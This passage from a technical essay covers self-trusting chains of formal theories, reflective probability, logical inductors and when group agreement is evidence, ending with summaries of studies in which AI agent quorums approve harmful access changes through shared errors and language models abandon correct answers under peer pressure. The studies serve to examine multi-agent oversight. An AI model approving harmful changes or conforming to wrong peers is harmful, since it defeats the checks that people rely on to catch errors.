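3. If Tₙ₊₁ proves λₙ₊₁, then λₙ₊₁ is true, by the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁.
4. If λₙ₊₁ is true, then λₙ is true.
5. So λₙ is true in either case.

This works for every n, so each agent finds a proof that a later agent will press the button, and none of them presses it. Every λₙ is false, so every theory in the line has proved a false sentence.

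The argument requires a program that lists the theories in the line, because each λₙ refers to all the later theories. Such a program exists if the agents are deterministic and write their successors' programs without outside input, since it can run the first agent, then its successor, and so on. Christiano and Fallenstein's agents avoid the paradox because step 3 requires more trust than a proof of consistency provides.

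Alexander's families on orders that are not well-founded contain lines of true theories with full trust between neighbours, but by the argument above, no program can list such a line.

### 1-consistency and 2-consistency

Some kinds of reliability are stronger than consistency but weaker than full soundness. A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is a number x such that every number y passes a check that may depend on x". Each sentence λₙ has this form because it means that there is an m greater than n such that no number codes a Tₘ-proof of λₘ.

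A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false Σ2 sentences. This is stronger than 1-consistency, which requires only that the theory prove no false Σ1 sentences (claims that some number passes a mechanical check). For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA is not 1-consistent" is 1-consistent but not 2-consistent.

Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list a line of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. The button argument gives another proof. Step 3 requires trust only in Σ2 theorems, and each member proves a false one.

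Their own proof gives a different reason why 2-consistency is enough. They add to elementary arithmetic the axiom that such a line exists, and show that the resulting theory proves its own consistency. Part of the axiom says that for every n, there is a proof in Tₙ that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent. This is a Π2 sentence, which means it has the form "for every number x there is a number y such that x and y pass a mechanical check". A 2-consistent theory remains consistent if we add any true Π2 sentence, so T₀ remains consistent if we add the claim that the endorsements continue from T₁ onwards. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. T₀ is therefore consistent with the claim that such a line starts at T₁, which gives the required consistency proof. By Gödel's second theorem, the expanded theory is inconsistent, so no such line exists.

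With 1-consistency, a computable line is possible. Pakhomov and Walsh use a fragment of PA called IΣ₂, in which induction applies only to Σ2 formulas. The nth member of their line consists of elementary arithmetic plus a false axiom with two parts:

- Some number p codes a proof in IΣ₂ of a false Σ1 sentence.
- If we start with elementary arithmetic and add statements of 1-consistency p − n times, the result is 1-consistent.

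No such p exists, because IΣ₂ is sound. Elementary arithmetic can rule out each particular number as a value for p, so every member can prove that p is greater than n, remove one of the supposed p − n steps, and prove the next member 1-consistent. The line counts down from a number that does not exist, much as Weaver's sequence of agents relied on κs without definite values. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that the false axiom never leads to a false Σ1 sentence, so all members are 1-consistent.

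| What each member is, and proves the next to be | Can a program list an endless line? |
|---|---|
| Consistent | yes, and all the members can be sound |
| 1-consistent | yes |
| 2-consistent | no |
| Sound | no |

Some stronger endorsements rule out every endless line, even those that no program can list. Pakhomov and Walsh consider theories about sets of numbers as well as numbers. A Π¹₁ sentence has the form "every set of numbers has property P", where P is expressible in arithmetic. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if every Π¹₁ sentence it proves is true. Π¹₁-sound theories that all include a standard base theory called ACA₀ cannot form an endless line in which each proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound. The proof is similar to the one for 2-consistency, but it covers all lines because a set of numbers can code any sequence of theories. Lutz and Walsh (2019), in *Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies*,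 mention another proof, in which an endless line would make the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals decrease forever, which is impossible.

### Lines described by formulas

The result about 2-consistency leaves open whether there is a line that a computer could list only with extra help. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether a computer could list one with an oracle for the halting problem, which would tell it whether any given program eventually stops. They also asked about a stronger oracle. Walsh hoped the answer to the first question would be yes, but Łełyk and Walsh found in December 2025 that the answer depends on how the line is described.

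When a program lists the line, each member can run it to find out which theory comes next. Without such a program, a member may have only a formula that describes the next theory, either by specifying its axioms or by specifying a program that lists them. With either kind of formula, the member proves that whatever fits the description is 2-consistent.

The table gives the results for 2-consistency. A Π1 formula says that every number passes a mechanical check.

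| What the formula specifies | A line exists for some formula of type | No line exists for any formula of type |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms of each member | Π1 | Σ1 |
| A program for each member | Π2 | Σ2 |

The answer to Montalbán and Shavrukov's first question is yes if a Π1 formula specifies axioms, because an oracle for the halting problem can decide whether such a formula holds of given numbers. The answer is no if the members refer to one another by a Σ2 description, because any sequence of programs that a computer can list with this oracle has such a description.

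Łełyk and Walsh adapt Visser's method to build the lines described by their axioms. They choose a theory W that is stronger than the members and proves no false Σ2 sentences. Member n has the axiom "the theory described as member n + 1 is 2-consistent", provided no number up to n codes a W-proof of a false Σ2 sentence. Checking this condition is not purely mechanical, because it depends on which Σ2 sentences are true.

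The condition always holds, so in the simplest version of the construction each member has just one axiom beyond the base theory, and someone who trusted W could write a program that lists the whole line. This does not contradict Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem, because the members cannot prove that the program's list matches the formula they use to refer to one another. Each member proves that the theory that fits the formula is 2-consistent but cannot prove which program lists it. Similarly, Alexander's machines could trust one another more fully when they did not know one another's codes.

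The simplest version needs a Σ2 formula. Łełyk and Walsh reduce this to a Π1 formula by replacing the extra axiom with many copies of itself joined by "and". The number of copies encodes evidence that the condition holds, so a reader of the axiom no longer has to search for it.

### Open questions

One version of the problem is only partly solved. Suppose each member of an infinite line proves that a particular program lists a 2-consistent theory, and a formula specifies which program belongs to which member, though the members need not use the formula in their proofs. Łełyk and Walsh show that the formula cannot be Σ2 if each member can also prove that some program fits the formula's description of the next member. They do not settle what happens without this condition.

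It is also unclear whether an endless line could consist of theories that mathematicians would consider for other reasons. The known examples depend on self-reference or other special constructions. Hamkins (2022) sets aside the requirement that the theories be natural before reviewing, in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, how endless descents arise "as a purely formal matter".

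In October 2026 Pakhomov and Lazar ruled out endless lines within one large family of theories. The family lies between ACA₀ and a much stronger theory called Bar Induction, and includes many systems that logicians study. They prove that consistency strength well-orders the family, so a line of members in which each proves the next consistent must end. They leave open what counts as a natural theory, and therefore whether the family includes every natural theory in that range.

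## Whether agreement makes soundness more probable

A reasoner that cannot prove its own soundness may still think that it is probably sound, and it may become more confident when others agree with it. By Bayes' rule, learning that a group agrees on a claim multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

P(the group agrees, if the claim is true) / P(the group agrees, if the claim is false).

Agreement is strong evidence for a claim if the members would probably have disagreed had it been false, but no evidence if they would have agreed on it even if it were false. Agreement can even count against a claim. For example, if two reasoners prove each other consistent, both are inconsistent.

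To apply this rule to soundness, we need reasoners that assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about their own probabilities.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Tarski proved that no language that includes arithmetic can define its own truth. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász showed that such a language can still contain a symbol for a reasoner's own probabilities. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

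Let P(φ) be the probability that the reasoner gives to φ, and let P('φ') be the term for that number in the reasoner's own language. The reasoner gives probability 1 to its axioms and obeys the usual laws of probability. It also satisfies a reflection principle, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

For example, a reasoner that gives φ probability 0.7 is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71. The same goes for any narrower range around 0.7, but the reasoner need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

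This small gap avoids a paradox. Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, considers the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the reasoner gave the sentence a probability below 0.3, the principle would make the reasoner certain that it was true, and if the probability were above 0.3, certain that it was false. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.3. A reasoner that knew this would conclude that the sentence is false, but this one knows only that the probability is extremely close to 0.3, and it assigns a 30% chance that the probability is slightly lower.

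A fixed-point theorem shows that suitable probabilities exist for any consistent set of axioms, but it doesn't show how to compute them. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* adapts the argument to get probabilities that a computer can approach in the limit, although it can't calculate how close its estimates are at any stage.

The principle guarantees self-knowledge, but not that the reasoner's other beliefs are true. The theorem covers every consistent set of axioms, including those of the doubter, D. The resulting reasoner is certain that PA is inconsistent, and it has accurate beliefs about how certain it is.

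Every reasoner that satisfies the principle is certain of something false. Let L be a sentence equivalent to P('L') < 1. If the reasoner gave L a probability below 1, the principle would make it certain that P('L') < 1, and therefore certain of L, which is a contradiction. So P(L) must be 1, which makes L false.

The reasoner also cannot recognise that it satisfies the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the reasoner must give probability 0 to the true claim that its probabilities are coherent and obey the principle in general. The post grew out of an attempt to design a reasoner that would start with a small probability for its own reflection principle and strengthen its self-trust by repeatedly conditioning on that principle. The plan fails because a reasoner cannot condition on a claim it gives probability 0.

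### What logical inductors trust

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a computable kind of reasoner called a logical inductor. It assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them each day as it sees more proofs. We can think of each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. By definition, no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum.

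This requirement leads to a form of self-trust. Very roughly, for a sentence φ and a probability p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

Suppose the inductor currently assigns φ a low probability. Its current probability for φ, conditional on its later assigning φ more than 95%, is still at least about 95%. The inductor therefore treats such an increase as good evidence for φ.

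The precise theorem allows for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be the sentence "my later self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the inductor assumes that the later probability is exactly 0.5, it gives φ a probability near 0, because φ is then false. If it assumes only that the later probability is extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ a probability of about 0.5. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one.

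The guarantee applies only in the long run, to sequences of sentences that a program can generate efficiently. It doesn't constrain the probabilities on any particular day. If we set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to 0 on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor.

*Logical Induction* also shows that, for any computable function f, an inductor that starts from PA becomes nearly certain, as n grows, that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. It learns the same about every other consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, even one much stronger than PA. It also learns to distrust inconsistent theories, often long before anyone could find the contradiction.

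However, its probability for Con(PA) itself never approaches 1 or 0. Suppose the price of a share in Con(PA) kept falling towards 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on, accumulating unlimited shares for at most $1 in total. Since PA never refutes Con(PA), it always remains possible that all these shares will pay out. The requirement on prices rules out this strategy, so the price must stay above some positive level. It must also stay below some level less than 1, by the same argument applied to the negation of Con(PA).

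Two inductors that start from different consistent theories can thus come to trust each other's theories for proofs of bounded length. A weaker inductor does not need the possibly exponentially long proofs required of members that have to prove bounded consistency. But each inductor gains this trust by its own checking, and would gain it even if the other inductor did not exist. It also comes to trust D in the same way, because D is consistent, so this trust is weaker than confidence in soundness.

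### Why trust and belief come apart

For provability, Löb's theorem makes trust equivalent to belief, because a reasoner can prove that its proof of φ would be reliable only if it already proves φ. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski points out that this equivalence fails under uncertainty. Someone can think their belief about φ is very probably accurate while giving φ a very low probability. For example, a mathematician might give a conjecture a 1% chance of being true and have good reason to think her estimates are reliable, but this confidence doesn't make the conjecture more likely.

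Let B(φ) mean "I give φ a probability above c", where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A reasoner that knows the laws of probability can prove that it gives ⊥ probability 0, so it proves B(⊥) → ⊥. If B met conditions P1 to P3, Löb's theorem would then give a proof of ⊥. So if the reasoner is consistent, B must violate at least one of these conditions, and Löb's theorem does not apply to B.

Distributivity, P2, fails first. Suppose c is 0.9, and φ and φ → χ each have probability 0.91. Then χ may have probability of only 0.82, because φ and φ → χ can each be false in a different 9% of cases. As *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* explains, two beliefs above the threshold c guarantee only that the conclusion has probability above 2c − 1. The proof of Löb's theorem uses P2 twice, and the guaranteed probability falls each time.

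Requiring complete certainty restores P2, but P3 then becomes "if I am certain of φ, I am certain that I am certain of φ". *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves that adding this condition to a minimal theory of self-referential probability produces a contradiction. Let λ be equivalent to "I am not certain of λ". The reasoner proves the following.

1. If I am certain of λ, I am certain that I am certain of λ, by the added condition.
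2. I would then be certain that λ is false, because being certain of λ would make it false.
3. I cannot be certain both of λ and of its negation, so I am not certain of λ.
4. This is what λ states, so λ is true.
5. Having proved λ, I am certain of it, which contradicts line 3.

The 2013 reflection principle avoids this argument. A reasoner that gives λ probability 1 is certain that this probability exceeds 0.999, or any other number below 1, but is not certain that it equals 1.

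The failure of Löb's theorem removes the obstacle to trusting oneself, but it also takes away the theorem that FairBots use to cooperate. Demski also notes that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on exactly which proof system each program uses, even when everyone involved thinks both systems are very probably sound.

### Payor's lemma with probabilities

Payor's lemma survives the change from proof to probability. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Demski proves that if a reasoner proves B(B(x) → x) → x, it proves x. The proof needs only two rules:

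- If the reasoner proves φ, it proves B(φ).
- If the reasoner proves φ → χ, it proves B(φ) → B(χ).

The second rule is weaker than P2 because it requires φ → χ to be proved, not just highly probable. The rule holds because χ must be at least as probable as any sentence that provably implies it. Payor's argument uses distributivity only once, to get from x to B(x) → x. Since x → (B(x) → x) is a tautology, the weaker rule is enough, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

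Demski did not show that the assumptions are acceptable. The two rules are consistent on their own, since a reasoner could satisfy them by giving every sentence probability 1. Adding the ordinary laws of probability would rule this out, because they give contradictions probability 0. Demski left open whether the rules and these laws are consistent together for a reasoner that can form sentences about its own probabilities.

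Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to settle this and to extend the lemma to groups. Three programs each have their own threshold for cooperating. Let e be the highest threshold and E the sentence "everyone cooperates". Each program cooperates if it gives the sentence "if E has a probability above e, then E" a probability above its own threshold. Kumar argues that under the 2013 reflection principle, all three cooperate.

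The argument assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. In a comment on the post, Demski objects that this is false, because the sentence L above has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note saying the post's framing was confused and should not be taken literally. The proof also treats the programs as if they had the same probabilities and differed only in their thresholds. The argument therefore does not establish this extension to several reasoners.

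We could try to repair it by letting B(φ) mean "every member gives φ a probability above its own threshold". If both of Demski's rules hold for each member, they hold for this B too, and the lemma follows even if members assign different probabilities. But this relies on the same system whose consistency Demski left open.

Even a successful extension of the lemma would help only with claims that the members can make true by acting on them. Like the original lemma, it would not let consistent members prove one another consistent.

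### Agreement that follows from a common starting point

In 1976, Robert Aumann published a theorem about two people who start with the same probabilities, called a common prior, and then receive different evidence. If the probability each now gives to φ is common knowledge between them, those two probabilities must be equal. The theorem does not show that the probability they agree on is accurate.

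The proof sorts all possible situations into classes within which A has the same evidence, and does the same for B. If the two probabilities are common knowledge, neither varies within some set of situations that is made up of whole classes for A and also of whole classes for B. A gives φ the same probability, q, in each of A's classes within the set. Averaging over those classes shows that the prior probability of φ, given the whole set, is also q. By the same argument, B's probability equals this prior probability, so it is q too.

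This proof does not require the prior to be accurate. If both people start by assigning a false claim a probability of 0.99 and never receive evidence that bears on it, they will agree on 0.99. They would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and their agreement gives an outsider no reason to believe the claim.

*Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) characterises common priors by principles that require a certain kind of coherence between different sets of later probabilities. A group can meet such a requirement and still be badly wrong about the world.

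Members can also agree without having used all the evidence they hold between them. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and A sees only the first and B only the second. Each assigns probability ½ to the coins matching, and this can be common knowledge. But if they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether the coins match.

### Voting with a shared flaw

Agreement is better evidence when the members can make mistakes independently. Suppose that five members vote on a yes-or-no question, and that each is right with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. The probability that at least three are right is

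10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

So the majority is more reliable than any member. For reasoners with fixed axioms, these probabilities describe an outsider's uncertainty about which members' axioms are true.

If there is also a 5% chance of a shared flaw that misleads everyone, such as a false axiom that all five accept, the majority can be right only in the other 95% of cases. Its reliability then falls to 0.95 × 0.942 = 0.895. Adding members brings this number closer to 0.95 but never above it.

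The table shows what happens in larger groups. The last column gives the probability that the members are right when the vote is unanimous.

| Members | Majority right, no shared flaw | Majority right, 5% chance of a shared flaw | Right if unanimous, 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.895 | 0.861 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.939 | 0.620 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.149 |

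In a large group, unanimity is evidence of the flaw. Without the flaw, 21 members who are each right 80% of the time would all be right together less than 1% of the time. The flaw makes them unanimous 5% of the time, so it is the more likely explanation when they all agree.

Dissent can therefore make a majority more credible. If the five members split four to one, the majority is right with probability 0.985, compared with 0.861 if the vote is unanimous. The dissenting vote rules out the flaw, which would have misled everyone.

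These figures assume that the flaw affects either everyone or no one and that all other mistakes are independent. If some questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, unanimity is better evidence than the table indicates. The ceiling does not depend on these assumptions, because if a flaw misleads a majority of the members 5% of the time, the majority is wrong at least that often.

Members with different origins can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers once hoped to avoid common faults by having separate teams write versions of the same program. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson showing that separately written versions can fail together.

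### When a group's trust in its own thinking is justified

Philosophers have asked a similar question about human groups. *First Steps in an Epistemology of Collective Intellectual Self-Trust* (El Kassar, 2022) describes a group's self-trust as an optimistic attitude towards its abilities and conclusions. The members believe that the group's thinking works properly, feel trust in it and act accordingly. They also recognise one another as members and are aware, at least implicitly, that they share this trust. Self-trust lets a group stop questioning itself and build on what it believes, which is useful if those beliefs are mostly right.

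El Kassar considers this trust justified, or "warranted", when it has a sound basis and leads to true beliefs, understanding and other intellectual goods. The group may hold some false beliefs, provided they are not "load-bearing walls" for its thinking. It also needs ways to correct its errors, with room for members to exchange views and dissent. Regular mistakes undermine the justification, but occasional ones do not. The justification applies only to particular subjects, so a group of football fans may have good reason to trust its judgement about football but not about anything else.

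El Kassar's example of unjustified self-trust is Querdenken, a movement in Germany and Austria that denied or played down COVID-19. Its members trusted one another strongly and dismissed outsiders as victims of deception. The group stayed confident despite obvious contradictions and failed predictions. Its members' agreement was poor evidence because they would have kept agreeing whatever happened.

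The conditions about correction and dissent fit the voting example well. A dissenting vote is informative only if members can dissent when they see a problem. If the group punishes or ignores dissent, its votes will be unanimous whether or not it is right. An outsider can observe how a group treats dissenters without knowing which of its beliefs are true.

But open discussion cannot expose an error that nobody in the group can notice. El Kassar's other conditions, that the group mostly reaches true beliefs and does not rely on false ones, concern facts outside the group. Members can only judge whether the group meets these conditions by using the same reasoning that is in question.

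### Groups of language models

Two papers from July 2026 examine shared error in groups of AI language models. One, by He and Yu, formally models systems in which several AI agents must approve a change, such as giving an account more access to a company's servers. Traditional designs protect against a limited number of malicious participants and assume that the rest judge correctly. He and Yu show that agents can follow every voting rule and still approve a harmful change, because they may share training data, instructions or sources. The number of required approvals must therefore allow for honest agents that make the same mistake as well as for malicious ones. Adding agents that are different in name improves safety only if it measurably reduces these shared mistakes.

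In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu tested whether models can resist bad influence from their peers. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw how other models had answered, and answered again. Changing an answer does harm exactly when the first answer was right, so to block only harmful changes, a model would have to know when its first answer was right. Across six families of models, the best available signals of whether it was right scored between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In group discussions of questions from a test of common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, and groups that started mostly wrong did so 0% to 32% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents did not help, and mixed groups did worse than their best member. Varied peer opinions did help, as models abandoned correct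 answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when their peers disagreed with one another. The models were much weaker than the best current ones, so the exact figures may be out of date.

### Measuring shared error

A group cannot tell from its votes alone how often its members share an error. Suppose two groups of five answer yes-or-no questions. On 95% of the questions, each member of either group has an independent 80% chance of being right. On the other 5%, a shared flaw misleads everyone in the first group, while everyone in the second group finds the right answer. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, each pattern of votes is as common in one group as in the other, and both groups are unanimous about 36% of the time. But the first group's majority is right 89.5% of the time, and the second's 94.5%.

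To find out whether a particular group's agreement is good evidence, we need to measure its shared errors without relying on the group's judgement. Someone could ask the members questions whose answers are known from another source and count how often they are all wrong together. If this never happened in 59 questions, a 5% rate of shared error would be hard to believe, because a group with that rate would get this result less than 5% of the time. To doubt a 1% rate as strongly, we would need 299 questions with no shared errors.

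The questions also have to be able to reveal the flaw. Suppose every member of a group reasons in D. Since D is consistent and includes PA, the members correctly answer every question that a finite calculation can settle. They could pass any number of such tests and still agree on the false claim that PA is inconsistent. Revealing this error requires a source that can settle questions about consistency, such as ZF, which proves that PA is consistent. The measure is then only as trustworthy as that source.
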